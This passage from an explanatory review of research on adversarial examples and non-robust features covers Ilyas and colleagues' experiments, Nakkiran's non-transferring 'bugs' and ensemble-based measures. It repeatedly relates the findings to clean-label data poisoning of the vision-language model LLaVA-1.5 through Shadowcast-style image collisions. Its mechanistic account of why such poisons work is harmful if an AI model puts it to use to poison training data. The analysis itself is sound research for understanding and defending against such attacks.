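A classifier trained from scratch on the non-robust set correctly classified 87.7% of CIFAR-10's ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original images. It could not have learned to do this directly from the trucks and frogs that people can see in the training set, because Ilyas and colleagues picked x₀ without regard to the label. Pictures of trucks, for example, carry the labels of every class, including "frog".

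The changes that make an image collide with a frog must therefore include patterns associated with frogs in ordinary photographs. If they had exploited only flaws in the first classifier's weights, the new classifier would have learned to respond to traces of those flaws, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new classifier had a different architecture from the old one. This suggests that in the dashboard case, a poisoned photograph of a low-fuel light contains faint patterns typical of check-engine photographs, rather than only arbitrary noise that moves the embedding.

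The lack of a limit on pixel changes weakens the comparison with poisons. The altered images tend to look more like x₀ than x, but the result doesn't show that the patterns would fit within a limit such as 8/255. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, accuracy fell to 45.6%, possibly because the resulting images were too unlike photographs.

They made the robust set by the same steps, except that g came from an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 48.2% under an attack that could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). Under the same attack, accuracy was 4.5% after ordinary training on the original images and 0.8% after training on the non-robust set. The training method was the same each time, so some of the difference in accuracy under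 attack must come from the images. Later work found that the robust set gave less protection than it first seemed to.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt both sets and found that only the images in the robust set visibly resemble the class they are meant to imitate. To match an embedding in the adversarially trained network, gradient descent had to produce something that people can recognise. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where adversarial training made collision much harder.

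### Random and fixed wrong labels

For the other two sets, Ilyas and colleagues did limit the perturbation, to a total length of at most 0.5. This is equivalent to changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by about 2.3/255. A limit of 8/255 per value allows more than three times that length. They chose a class t for each image, used PGD to perturb the image so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to t, and labeled it t.

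In the random-label set, t is drawn at random for each image. In the fixed-label set, t is always the next class in the list, so every airplane is labeled "automobile" and every automobile is labeled "bird". All the labels in this set look wrong to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiments on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 results. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

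| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Non-robust set | 87.7 | 81.5 | |
| Robust set | 85.4 | 84.5 | |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The replication came out about ten points lower for fixed labels, but still far above that level.

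The fixed-label result is stronger evidence because the visible content of each image points to the wrong class. A classifier that learned from that content would label ordinary airplanes as automobiles and get almost everything wrong. To label an ordinary airplane correctly, the classifier has to recognise airplane patterns that it was trained on only as faint perturbations to pictures of trucks. Those pictures are labelled "airplane" because truck is the last class in the list and the labels wrap around to the first.

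The two-coordinate example of Gaussian classes shows why a useless feature could not produce this result. Suppose the attacker moves every point by 0.2 towards the opposite class in each coordinate and gives it the opposite label. In the original example, the brittle second coordinate predicts the class, and a classifier trained on the moved points learns the weights (−0.8, 40). The wrong labels give the first weight the wrong sign, but the second has the correct sign and outweighs it, so the classifier gets about 93% of ordinary points right. In the altered example, the second coordinate has a mean of 0 in both classes. The new classifier still puts nearly all its weight there, because the attack has made that coordinate predict the labels of the moved points. This classifier does no better than chance on ordinary points.

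Ilyas and colleagues also measured which kind of pattern the new classifier relied on more. On ordinary images, it scored 43.7% under the true labels and 16.2% under the shifted labels, which counted calling an airplane an automobile as correct. They then made another fixed-label set by perturbing images against an adversarially trained classifier, which should have few non-robust features to exploit. A new classifier trained on that set scored 5.8% under the true labels and 65.5% under the shifted ones, so it had learned from the images' visible content.

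There was no valid way to tune the classifiers, because held-out images from the altered sets also have wrong labels. Repeated use of the standard test set could also have inflated the scores. In a check on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the fixed-label classifier scored 44% and the random-label classifier 55%.

The other concerns Restricted ImageNet, whose classes are very unequal. It combines 203 of ImageNet's original classes, 118 of them kinds of dog. If the test images keep those proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. But the fixed-label set gives every dog some other label, and at most about a tenth of its images are labelled "dog", so a classifier that simply favoured the most common label in that set would do very badly.

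### The same perturbations under the original labels

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 per pixel value so that a trained classifier would misclassify it. New classifiers trained on these images with their original, correct labels, as in a clean-label poison, got 6.25% of ordinary test images right, which is worse than guessing. Training instead with the labels that the first classifier gave the perturbed images raised accuracy to 75.69%.

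Random noise with the same budget left accuracy at 90.52%, so the size of the perturbations does not explain the drop in accuracy. The new classifiers also fitted their training data well. In the experiment with original labels, they correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations.

Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the images of each class towards one other class to see what the classifiers had learned. A new classifier trained on dog images that were perturbed towards cats but still labelled "dog" classified ordinary cat images as dogs. The dashboard model makes the same kind of error with check-engine lights.

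Shafahi and colleagues gave a related account of their own poisons, comparing training on a poison to adversarial training because the network learns to keep a perturbed image in its base class. This makes the network harder to fool with base-class images perturbed towards the target, but as a side effect it also puts the unaltered target image in the base class.

The effect in Fowl and colleagues' experiments depends on perturbing nearly all the training data. When a tenth of the images were clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34%, slightly more than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. A classifier that is also trained on clean, correctly labeled cat images can learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. The frozen encoder in *Shadowcast* could not learn new features this way, which may be why far fewer poisons were enough.

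### Whether robust features leak in

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noticed that the random-label set could teach a classifier about robust features after all. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which a perturbation can change by at most 0.1. Assigning labels of 1 ("cat") and −1 ("dog") at random gives the product of feature and label an average of 0. The attack then moves each image's feature by 0.1 towards its new label, which raises the average to 0.1. With enough training images, a classifier could detect this slight correlation and use it to tell cats from dogs in ordinary images.

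Fixed labels prevent this because every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the average product starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A classifier that learned from the feature would label ordinary cats as dogs and ordinary dogs as cats. Engstrom and colleagues say this concern was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-label set.

Goh measured the leakage with ten features from a linear classifier trained to be robust. He trained a new linear classifier on the random-label set using only those features, and it correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The same procedure on the fixed-label set gave 6.81% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concludes that a good part of the random-label result may come from robust features, but non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-label result.

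Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the random-label accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage accounts for a larger share. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, that share is 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound because it uses only linear features. Ilyas and colleagues got a comparable result with deep networks. They built the random-label set by attacking an adversarially trained classifier, which should mostly change robust features, and the new classifier reached 25.2% accuracy.

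Leakage is also a concern for the non-robust set, the one made of collisions. Its starting images are random too, and its pixel changes had no limit, so robust patterns from the target image had even more room to enter. The classifier trained on this set fails almost completely under attack, which shows that brittle patterns strongly influence its answers but doesn't rule out leakage. The case that collisions rely on non-robust features therefore needs both experiments. Training on the non-robust set shows that matching an embedding transfers information about the target's class, and training on the fixed-label set shows that small perturbations can carry such information in non-robust form. Neither experiment combines a matched embedding, a small perturbation budget and fixed labels.

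### Whether the new classifier copies the old one

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers another explanation of the results. An existing classifier determined which perturbations went with which labels, so the training set contains information about that classifier, and the new classifier may only be learning that information. This would be an indirect form of model distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one by training on its outputs.

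To show that perturbations are not necessary, Wallace trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled. A new classifier trained on these unperturbed images with the first classifier's wrong labels still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

The training images can even come from a different task than the test images. Wallace trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new classifier trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels then recognised 91% of real digits. In a third demonstration, he gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, so the data had no pattern to learn. A small network memorised the labels, and Wallace perturbed the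 points to change its predictions. A new network trained on the perturbed points with those wrong predictions as labels classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that if this is distillation, it passes on features, which is their own hypothesis. The new classifier can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiments also work between different architectures. They suggest that Wallace's partly trained classifier had linked green backgrounds with frogs and so labeled a horse on grass as a frog. Training on that mistake teaches the new classifier the same link, which holds in the dataset and so helps it recognize real frogs.

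They also doubt that a deep network can be recovered from just any set of inputs labelled with its predictions. This works for a linear classifier, which has few enough parameters, but an attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from its outputs on random noise failed. Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples support this doubt, because new classifiers learn little of use from them even though their labels agree with the attacked model's predictions. Fowl and colleagues also tried a version of Wallace's test with unrelated images, using a CIFAR-10 classifier to label photographs of house numbers. A new classifier trained on these photographs was much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained on relabelled adversarial examples. Copying a classifier through unrelated images thus seems to work for simple digits but not for more varied photographs.

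Wallace's experiments show that success on ordinary images after training on wrong labels isn't enough to show that the useful patterns are non-robust, because a green background is visible and would survive a small perturbation. Showing that the patterns are non-robust requires the fixed-label set, where the visible content consistently points to the wrong class. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to as explanations of poisons, because on either account the perturbed image carries information about the target's class that a network with different weights can use.

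Engstrom and colleagues also respond to the view that these findings are not specific to adversarial examples, since models are known to rely on many superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They welcome evidence that classifiers can learn from only the high-frequency part of images, the fine detail that people barely notice, as another case of models using patterns that look meaningless to people. But they think most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, rather than as a result of useful features.

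The broader principle is probably right, but it is too general to explain a collision. A model that recognises boats by the water around them relies on a superficial correlation, but changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a 255-point scale can't add convincing water to a photograph. Collisions require correlations with patterns faint enough to fit within that limit, and the fixed-label experiment is evidence that such correlations exist.

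### Learning from perturbations and transfer

If perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features, then the networks most easily fooled by transferred perturbations should also learn best from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on a fixed-label set made by perturbing images against a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also measured how often perturbations made against the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained classifiers of the same architectures. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-label set were also fooled more often.

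The trend held when a transfer counted as successful only if the second classifier chose the attacker's intended class. This stricter count is more relevant to poisons, which have to move an image towards a particular concept.

Five architectures are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect both measurements. For example, an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might share its flaws as well as its features. Shared flaws could explain the transfer, but they would not help a classifier recognise ordinary photographs after training on the fixed-label set. The correlation between the two measurements therefore favours shared features as the explanation for the transfer.

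This would also explain why *Shadowcast*'s poisons still work on LLaVA-1.5, though less well, when they are made with other models' encoders. Those encoders may share only some of LLaVA-1.5's non-robust features.

### Medical images and larger datasets

Photographs collected from the internet might contain unusually many incidental patterns, such as traces of particular cameras or websites. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for non-robust features in medical images instead. They repeated the random-label experiment on five classification tasks, with images including tissue slides, X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

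In all five tasks, classifiers trained only on the perturbed images scored well above chance on ordinary ones. On tissue slides in nine classes, the balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to see how much accuracy classifiers lose when they rely mostly on robust features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the test images were damaged by noise, blur, compression or similar changes, the adversarially trained classifier averaged 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary one. The classifiers trained only on perturbed images dropped to just above chance on damaged images in every task except pneumonia. The patterns they had learned are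 useful as long as the images aren't altered. This fits the description of non-robust features, although testing with blur and noise differs from testing with an attack.

The study shares the weakness that Goh identified. Mouton and colleagues say that above-chance accuracy must come from non-robust features alone, but they assigned the wrong labels at random, so robust features could also have contributed. A fixed-label version would show how much robust features contributed. The study also used only 32 × 32 pixel images and one type of convolutional network, whereas CLIP's image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a vision transformer.

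Fowl and colleagues ran a larger experiment on over a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They perturbed each class towards another by at most 4/255 per pixel value, kept the original labels, and trained a new classifier on the result. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 66.56% to 3.57%. When they instead perturbed each image towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, accuracy fell only to 45.07%. They suggest that these perturbations concentrated on a few classes, so using them would have helped the new classifier little in training. A consistent link between a pattern and a label seems to matter for learning, and *Shadowcast* provides one by pairing every low-fuel photograph with a check-engine photograph.

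All these experiments train supervised classifiers on a fixed list of classes. They show that perturbations can carry enough information to teach a classifier to tell frogs from trucks, but not that they can teach finer distinctions, such as between two dashboard lights, or that an encoder trained on captions could learn from them too. The equivalent experiment for CLIP would pair each collided image with its target's caption, train a new CLIP-style encoder on the pairs, and test whether it could match ordinary photographs with their captions.

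## Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

The training experiments show that the perturbations found by ordinary PGD carry information about the target class, but not that a perturbation needs this information to fool a classifier. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one classifier almost every time, yet a new classifier trained on them learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs. If collisions can work the same way, a poisoned image of a low-fuel light could exploit a flaw in one encoder's weights without containing even a faint trace of a check-engine light.

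### Fooling one classifier but not its siblings

Nakkiran's method uses other classifiers to filter out perturbations that transfer. If perturbations transfer because networks share features, a perturbation that misleads only one network probably exploits something peculiar to that network's weights.

He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the classifier f to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image x of class y and a target class t, his attack minimises

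L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the classification loss. The first term falls as f becomes more confident that the image belongs to t, and ordinary PGD uses only this term. The second term rises if the other ten become less confident of the true class.

The two-coordinate example shows what this filters out. In the original version, the second coordinate predicts the class, and every well-trained classifier gives it a weight of about 40, so a perturbation that uses it to change one classifier's answer changes the others' too. In the altered version, the second coordinate doesn't predict the class, and one classifier might give it a weight of 40 while another gives it −40. Both give the image (1, 0) a score of 1. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 changes the first classifier's score to −7 and the second's to 9, so only the first changes its answer.

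Nakkiran then trained another ResNet-18 that the attack had not used and counted how often it chose the attacker's target class. He also repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table gives his results in percent for two budgets, 8/255 per pixel value and a Euclidean distance of 2.5.

| Attack | Fools the attacked classifier | Transfers to a new classifier | New training: accuracy on true labels | New training: accuracy on shifted labels |
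|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The modified attack works about as well as PGD against the model it targets, but its adversarial examples almost never transfer to other models. The classifier trained on these images learned to call airplanes "automobile" and so on, as a person would, which is why it did so well under the shifted labels.

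The 2.5% result doesn't rule out a useful but weak pattern in the perturbations, because a network can fit the fixed-label set from the visible content alone and ignore that pattern. Random wrong labels fix this problem, because the visible content then doesn't predict the label. Crawford and colleagues ran both versions in their 2026 replication. With fixed labels, the new classifier got 7.8% of ordinary images right, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD. With random labels, it got 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. Guessing gives 10%, so a new network can barely use whatever these perturbations contain.

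### What the original authors made of it

Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and take it as support for their view. They had plotted how well architectures learn from perturbations against how often the perturbations transfer, and when they added Nakkiran's images, the new point fell on the existing trend line. Perturbations chosen not to transfer were useless for learning, as expected if transfer comes from shared features.

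Engstrom and colleagues disagree with Nakkiran about ordinary PGD. Nakkiran suspects that features get into its perturbations by "leakage". For example, an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues answer that if only a small amount of the features leaked in, a classifier trained on the fixed-label set would rely mainly on the visible content, but theirs relied more on the perturbations.

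Nakkiran's own PGD runs weaken this reply. With the Euclidean budget, the new classifier's predictions matched the perturbations slightly more often than the visible content, but at 8/255 per pixel value they matched the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Which pattern the classifier mainly learns therefore seems to depend on details of the attack and the training. The perturbations carry some useful features in either case, since 23.7% is well above chance even though the visible content pointed to a different class.

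### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's other counterexample is a task whose data contain no brittle patterns to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (values near 1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the images are mislabeled. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

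He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. That change is a tenth of the noise already in the images, or a little over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Wrong labels in the training data make the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. A white image labelled "black" differs from thousands of other white images only in its noise, so to fit it, the network's output has to change from "white" to "black" over a very short distance. An attacker can exploit the same steep changes on images the network has never seen. If every label were correct, the network could fit the data without them. The pixel noise is also necessary, because otherwise mislabelled images would be identical to correctly labelled ones and no network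 could fit both. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

Theoretical work had already suggested this. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proved that any method that fits noisy labels exactly must have adversarial examples, and that with enough data they lie arbitrarily close to every possible input. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) showed that the link between memorised label errors and adversarial vulnerability holds for every data distribution. They also found that uniformly random label errors increase this vulnerability more than the errors typical of real datasets, so the squares, whose errors are uniform, probably overstate the effect for ordinary photographs.

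Engstrom and colleagues call the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can make a network vulnerable. They add that standard networks stay robust on this task without label noise or overfitting, which they think confirms that the dataset matters. The dataset does matter, but a wrong label is not a predictive pattern, so the squares still show vulnerability without non-robust features. Captions from the internet must include many that don't fit their pictures. Whether this makes CLIP vulnerable in the same way depends on how closely it fits the mismatched captions among its 400 million training pairs, which the squares experiment doesn't test.

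### When a useful pattern fails to transfer

Using transfer to detect features assumes that different networks use the same features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate sets of features. A perturbation that reverses one model's features then leaves the other model unaffected, even though both sets may be predictive.

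Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found something similar in practice. They trained two ResNet-18s from the same initial weights, so the networks differed only in the randomness of training. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image, within a Euclidean distance of 1, so that the two networks would assign it to different random classes. New ResNet-18s trained on these images with the first network's wrong labels reached 50.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, and those trained with the second's reached 59.2%. A single perturbation could therefore carry useful patterns for two classes, and near-identical networks could respond to different patterns. The labels were random, so visible patterns may account for some of the accuracy, as in Goh's objection to Ilyas and colleagues.

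One of their results complicates the simple picture. When the two attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and an older design, VGG-16, a new ResNet-18 learned nothing from images with the VGG-16's wrong labels and scored 10.2%. A new VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels reached 71.0%. The perturbations contained useful patterns, but a test that used only ResNets would have missed them.

If adversarial examples fail to transfer, that is evidence that they lack features the tested networks share, but weaker evidence that they lack predictive patterns in general. Nakkiran's evidence is stronger than a transfer test alone because new networks also failed to learn from his images.

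### Measuring how far an attack relies on features

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but not how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues devised a measure for this. For each classifier they attack, they train four more with the same architecture and procedure but different starting weights, and average the four outputs. Writing f̃ for this average, x for the original image and x′ for the perturbed one, the score is

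JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. For lists p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for an ordinary image of the original class and an ordinary image of the class the attack produced. Dividing by it puts more and less confident ensembles on the same scale. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the outputs of the four other classifiers, so it is a bug in the attacked classifier. A score of 1 means that it changed their outputs as much as replacing the image with a real one from the new class would.

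Suppose the four classifiers give a photograph of a cat a 95% probability of being a cat and 5% of being a dog, and typically give photographs of dogs the reverse. Each of two perturbations makes the attacked classifier label the cat photograph "dog".

| Image | Ensemble's probability of "cat" | Ensemble's probability of "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cat | 95% | 5% | |
| First perturbation | 94% | 6% | 0.02 |
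| Second perturbation | 10% | 90% | 0.93 |

The first perturbation is a bug, and the second changes features that all the classifiers use. Crawford and colleagues expect real attacks to lie on a continuum between the two.

They applied the measure to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen class and scored only the attacks that succeeded. They did the same for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255.

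| Budget per pixel value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | | |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | | |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | | | 14.2% | 18.1% |
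| 32/255 | | | 1.4% | 2.3% |

With ordinary training, about half of the successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs, though most attacks fail at that budget. At 8/255, almost no successful attacks are bugs. The same happened with a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the share below 0.05 fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

Bugs still exist at a budget of 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of images because its objective penalised everything else. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape the loss throughout training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to use them once the budget is large enough. Bugs often need a smaller change, which would explain why they dominate when the budget is tiny.

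A threshold of 0.05 is strict, however. In the cat example, a fall in the ensemble's confidence from 95% to 90% gives a score of about 0.10. Only 0.2% of the attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 score below 0.10, compared with 10.3% on SVHN. These shares show that pure bugs are rare at 8/255, but they don't measure how many attacks rely wholly on features. The measure also has the same weakness as transfer tests, because it would count a predictive pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it.

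### Flips, crops and small rotations

Crawford and colleagues also tested for features without relying on other networks. Their classifiers had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which favours patterns that survive such changes. A perturbation that uses those patterns should also survive the changes.

They made one set of perturbed test images with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, at a budget of 16/255, and applied the random changes to both. The attacked classifier still gave the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images. It did so for 3.9% of Nakkiran's non-transferring images, and 85.7% of them went back to their original class.

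A flaw that disappears when the picture shifts slightly is very different from a pattern that the network has learned to recognise wherever it appears. This test agrees with the ensemble measure, so the score is less likely to reflect only chance differences between networks. But the test compares only the two extremes, at twice the usual budget, and doesn't show how partly transferring perturbations behave. Crawford and colleagues note that the result depends on how strong the training augmentations are. CLIP's only augmentation was random square crops, so its training did less to favour patterns that survive a rotation or a change of colour.

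### What sharpness-aware minimisation changes

If random changes to an image undo a bug, the bug must occupy a small region of the space of images. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target class around individual perturbed images and found that, around bugs, it was low only in a narrow region. Around feature-based adversarial images, the loss was about as flat as it was around natural photographs. This led them to a training method that aims to make the loss flat with respect to the network's weights.

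Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change to them:

minimise over w the average of max L(w + v; x, y), with ‖v‖ ≤ r

Adversarial training has the same form, except that the worst-case change is to the image. The two are related because a layer of a network multiplies its input by its weights, so a change to either changes the product. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM makes classifiers more robust without training on adversarial examples. In one comparison, SAM raised accuracy under a small attack from 3.4% to 25.4% and accuracy on ordinary images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training gave more than 50% accuracy under the same attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than ten points.

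Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to SAM making a network rely more on robust features. They prove this for a linear classifier with one robust feature and n faint ones. In that classifier, SAM with a small weight perturbation of size r multiplies the ratio of the robust feature's weight to the faint features' total weight by about 1 + ⅔r². This increase is consistent with their explanation, but it is small. At r = 0.1, the ratio rises by less than 1%.

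Crawford and colleagues tested the explanation on real networks and came to a different conclusion. SAM removed many of the bugs. It cut the share of successful attacks at 1/255 that scored below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%, and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. The researchers then measured the smallest perturbation that changed the features a network relies on. They used the ensemble's gradients to guide the attack and checked whether it fooled the network in question. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.013 per pixel value (about 3.3/255) with or without SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training.

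SAM thus seems to protect against bugs but leave the non-robust features as brittle as before. At 8/255, where attacks are large enough to use those features, SAM gave no protection. Accuracy under attack was 0.6%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' account, at least for the networks that Crawford and colleagues trained.

Sharpness alone does not reliably distinguish bugs from safe regions. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) prove that flatness keeps the loss steady only near the point where it is measured. They find that attacks often move an image through a sharp region into a wide, flat one where the network is confidently wrong, which is consistent with feature-based attacks having flat surroundings. Their formula for sharpness in a network's last layer includes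 the sum of ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) over the classes, where ŷⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. This sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Some of the sharpness around bugs could therefore come from low confidence in the wrong answer rather than from a separate mechanism.

### From small classifiers to encoders

For small, normally trained classifiers, the evidence suggests that perturbations within *Shadowcast*'s limit of 8/255 carry useful features. That limit is more than twice the average change needed to alter the features of Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, and ordinary gradient attacks of that size almost always affect the ensemble.

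The ensemble measure may not work for a CLIP-style encoder, because it assumes that networks with different starting weights end up with similar decision boundaries. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence for this in convolutional networks but warn that it may fail for other architectures and datasets. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a vision transformer that learned from captions. Testing the assumption properly would mean training several copies of the encoder from scratch on the same 400 million image-caption pairs.

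The budgets don't carry over directly either. A change of 8/255 in every value has a Euclidean length of about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 18 for the 336 × 336 pixel images LLaVA-1.5 uses. The greater length makes both features and bugs easier for an attacker to reach, so attacks could switch from one to the other at a higher or lower budget than in a small classifier.

The most important difference is that an attack on a classifier can use whichever patterns of the target class are easiest to add, while a collision has to match a whole embedding. Some of the embedding's coordinates may reflect patterns that any good encoder would learn, and others accidents of one encoder's weights. The same perturbation could then close part of the distance with features and part with bugs. The ensemble score can't separate these parts, because it compares class probabilities, and the coordinates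 of separately trained encoders don't correspond to each other.

A frozen encoder also removes one reason to expect useful features in the poison. Nakkiran remarked that perturbations like those in the fixed-label experiment could poison a training set, but his bugs would work poorly for this because new networks learn so little from them. In *Shadowcast*, the encoder that processes the poison during training can be the same one the attacker used to make it. Its weights haven't changed, so any flaw in them remains, and a bug that moves the embedding to the right place would work as well as a feature. The poisons that transferred from other models' encoders are harder to explain with bugs.

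## Whether non-robust features hold up across training methods

The experiments on non-robust features mostly used classifiers trained with labels. CLIP was trained with captions instead, so it might not rely on the same patterns as a supervised classifier. Many kinds of training should pick up non-robust features if these are patterns that help predict what a photograph shows. But if they are a by-product of training with labels, the classifier experiments do little to explain why a low-fuel light can collide with a check-engine light in CLIP.

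### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods, which train an encoder on images alone:

- SimCLR is a contrastive method. It brings together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images.
- MAE hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
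- DDPM, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images.

They used supervised classifiers to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. They then trained encoders on each version, froze them and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output. Their score, relative usefulness, is the accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original images.

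| Dataset and training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SimCLR | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The robust version works for every training method, while the non-robust version works well only for supervised training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compare these features to backdoor patterns, which are meaningless marks that a classifier can learn to link to a class. In their view, a feature is truly useful only if it gives good results under several training methods.

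This test is stricter than the one Ilyas and colleagues set, and it may underrate the non-robust images. Supervised training rewards a network for finding the faint pattern in each image, because only that pattern matches the label. SimCLR trains its encoder without labels, and the encoder can tell the images apart by their visible content, which is unrelated to the label. A low score could therefore mean that SimCLR didn't reward learning the pattern, even though the pattern was present. Training with captions, like training with labels, does reward learning it.

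Another experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. They used self-supervised encoders to make non-robust images from random noise, so that there was no misleading picture. Training on the images made with SimCLR gave 60.02% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when the new encoder also used SimCLR, but only 18.71% with supervised training. When the images were made from photographs instead, the accuracies were 41.80% and 22.18%. Supervised training had the labels in both cases, so a missing incentive can't explain why it learned so little. At least some non-robust features seem to matter much more under one training method than another.

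Adversarial attacks showed a similar pattern. Adversarial examples that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when both encoders were ResNet-50s.

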